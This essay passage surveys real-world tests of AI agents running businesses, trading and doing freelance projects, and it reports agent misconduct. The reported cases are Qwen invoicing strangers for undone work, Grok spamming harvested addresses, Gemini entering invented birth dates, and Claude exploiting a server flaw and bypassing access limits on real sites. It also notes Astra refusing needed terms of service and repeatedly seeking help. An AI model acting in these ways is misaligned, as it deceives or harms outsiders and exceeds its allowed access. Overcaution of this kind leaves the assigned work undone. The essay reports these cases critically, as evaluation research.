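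In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and email, and the agents had to work without human help. They couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
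| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did the least, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it by losing no money. Astra spent only $65 on advertising for each business. It wouldn't agree to the terms of service of websites that the businesses needed, and it asked for human help 21 times.

Fable was the only model that sold steadily, mostly energy reports for builders and funeral programmes printed the same day. The funeral business had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses, $338 from two sales, and the biggest loss, $503. Across its five businesses, Fable spent about $2.45 for every dollar it earned. All 12 sales in the test came through Google advertisements. About 4% of people who click on an advertisement typically buy something when people run the business, but only 1.7% of those who clicked on Fable's advertisements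 did.

These results don't match the simulated ones well. GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 in September, but its successor sold nothing here, while Fable 5.2 had finished twelfth in the simulator. Five businesses per model is too few to rank the models, but a high bank balance in the simulator doesn't guarantee any real customers.

The test was also very short, with the businesses opening on a Monday and the test ending that Thursday. Businesses have to pay for advertising before it brings in repeat customers or recommendations, so most human founders would also have been losing money by then. Andon Labs concludes that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. It also runs the platform that hosted the businesses, so it has a commercial interest in saying that the models are getting close.

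Two tests by Bottleneck Labs had looser rules and worse results. In one, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over a small iPhone app with 61 users and was given $350 and 24 hours to grow the business as much as possible. It made some sensible changes to the code, but gained only five users and no revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, but the agent's cash fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of computing.

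The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned no revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them advertising. Almost every agent spent most of its time idle, and one put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours straight.

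Comparing Andon Labs' test with this one suggests that rules matter a lot. Fable was banned from contacting strangers and found buyers through advertising, while Qwen and Grok had no such ban and immediately started sending spam. But the models, budgets and tools also differed, so the rules may not fully explain the difference.

### Trading with real money

A trading contest avoids most of these difficulties, because an agent needs no customers or suppliers and its score is its account balance. In October 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which it gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, which let traders bet on price movements with borrowed money. The models traded without human help for a little over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model gained about 5%. The other four lost between 30% and 63%, and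 GPT-5 came last.

Each model had one run in one market, so the ranking is weak evidence of skill. If six traders each had a one-in-four chance of finishing ahead by luck, and their results were independent, at least one would do so 82% of the time. In a second season, on American shares, an early version of Grok 4.20 came first with a gain of about 12%. The released Grok 4.20 later went bankrupt in all three of its runs on CEO-Bench. Two weeks of share trading is too little evidence to show whether the model is good at trading but bad at running a company.

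The losses are a little more informative. Four of the six models lost at least 30% in about two weeks, which takes large bets as well as bad luck. A cautious trader with no skill would have lost far less.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is somewhat less realistic but has a much larger sample. It consists of freelance projects that people had already been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game design. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the 240 projects span 23 fields and took professionals more than 6,000 hours. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. A few large projects raise the average to about 25 hours and $600.

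An agent receives the client's brief and does the whole project. Human evaluators then compare its work with what the paid professional delivered. The index's automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept, but in the test no client pays the agent or changes the brief halfway through.

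When the index first appeared, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. Eight months later, in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, or about 39 projects, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to The Decoder. With 240 projects, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance. None of the tests with real customers can support even this modest comparison between models.

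The fast rise is good evidence that agents are improving at paid work beyond programming. But they aren't yet much use to clients, because at 16%, a client who gave an agent six projects would get about one acceptable result and would have to check all six to find it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, also point out that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a freelancer's whole job. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree on a price and work out what the clients want, and a founder has to do all that and decide what to sell.

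### Costs that don't appear in the budget

Starting capital is often the smallest expense. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on computing, or $400 of computing per agent. An agent that had doubled its $300 in starting capital would still have lost $100 after computing costs. The losses in Andon Labs' test of 15 businesses do not include computing costs.

The results also seldom include the time people spent helping. People restocked Claudius's fridge, reviewed Luna's dismissal and talked Anthropic's agents out of an illegal contract. If an experienced manager had charged for those hours, Project Vend might have had fewer profitable weeks. Reading the logs also takes time, because a long test can produce hundreds of millions of tokens. Kapoor and colleagues admit that even a careful search may miss something important.

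The tests also burden people who never agreed to take part. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents sent 2,797 spam emails. If each took 30 seconds to read and delete, the recipients lost about 23 hours in total. The company cancelled the invoices immediately and shut down the accounts, but a person who opens a bill for work they never ordered may worry before learning it's void. In AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. During Andon Labs' December test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered a made-up date of birth on sign-up forms, which outside a simulator can be a false statement made in a real company's name. Fable 5.2 refused to enter one.

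Some researchers try to limit the harm. The CRUX team stopped both of its rehearsals before the submission stage to avoid wasting Apple's reviewers' time. But there is generally no rule that protects people who receive an agent's emails the way consent rules protect patients in drug trials.

Even a developer's own tests can affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude had done things on real websites that it shouldn't have. It had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal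 and says it notified each agency.

Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This was a reasonable precaution, but without live internet access an agent can't deal with real suppliers or customers, so the developer has to go back to copies and simulations, with all their weaknesses. As agents get better at acting in the world, realistic tests can do more harm, and careful developers may run fewer of them.

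### What one success or fifteen failures can prove

The app test proved that an agent could get an app through Apple's process with very little help, but it gave little information about how often agents would succeed. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could have produced the same result.

Failures are only slightly more informative. None of the 15 businesses made a profit, which rules out a high success rate under the same conditions but not a modest one. If each had an independent 18% chance of making money, all 15 would still fail about one time in twenty. But each model ran five of the businesses, so the results weren't independent, and the evidence is even weaker.

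The repeated mistakes are more informative than the totals. Claudius invented a payment account, the CRUX agent invented a phone number, and Gemini 4 Neon invented dates of birth. Mona forgot its orders, Luna forgot its own policy, and the CRUX agent lost its login details. These agents used models from different years and two different companies, and different teams ran some of the tests. The weaknesses are therefore unlikely to come from one particular set-up, though nobody can say what percentage of the time they occur. Developers can also work on them, as Anthropic did when it showed Claudius what each item had cost.

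The customers in these tests weren't typical either. Anthropic's employees enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper, which made it look worse than it would have in an ordinary shop. Some of the café's first visitors probably came because an AI ran it, which would make the agent look better for a few weeks.

Almost none of the business tests included a human for comparison. Andon Labs' 15 businesses lost an average of $183 each, before computing costs. Nobody has given 15 human founders $1,000 and the same 77 hours, so we don't know whether they would have lost less.
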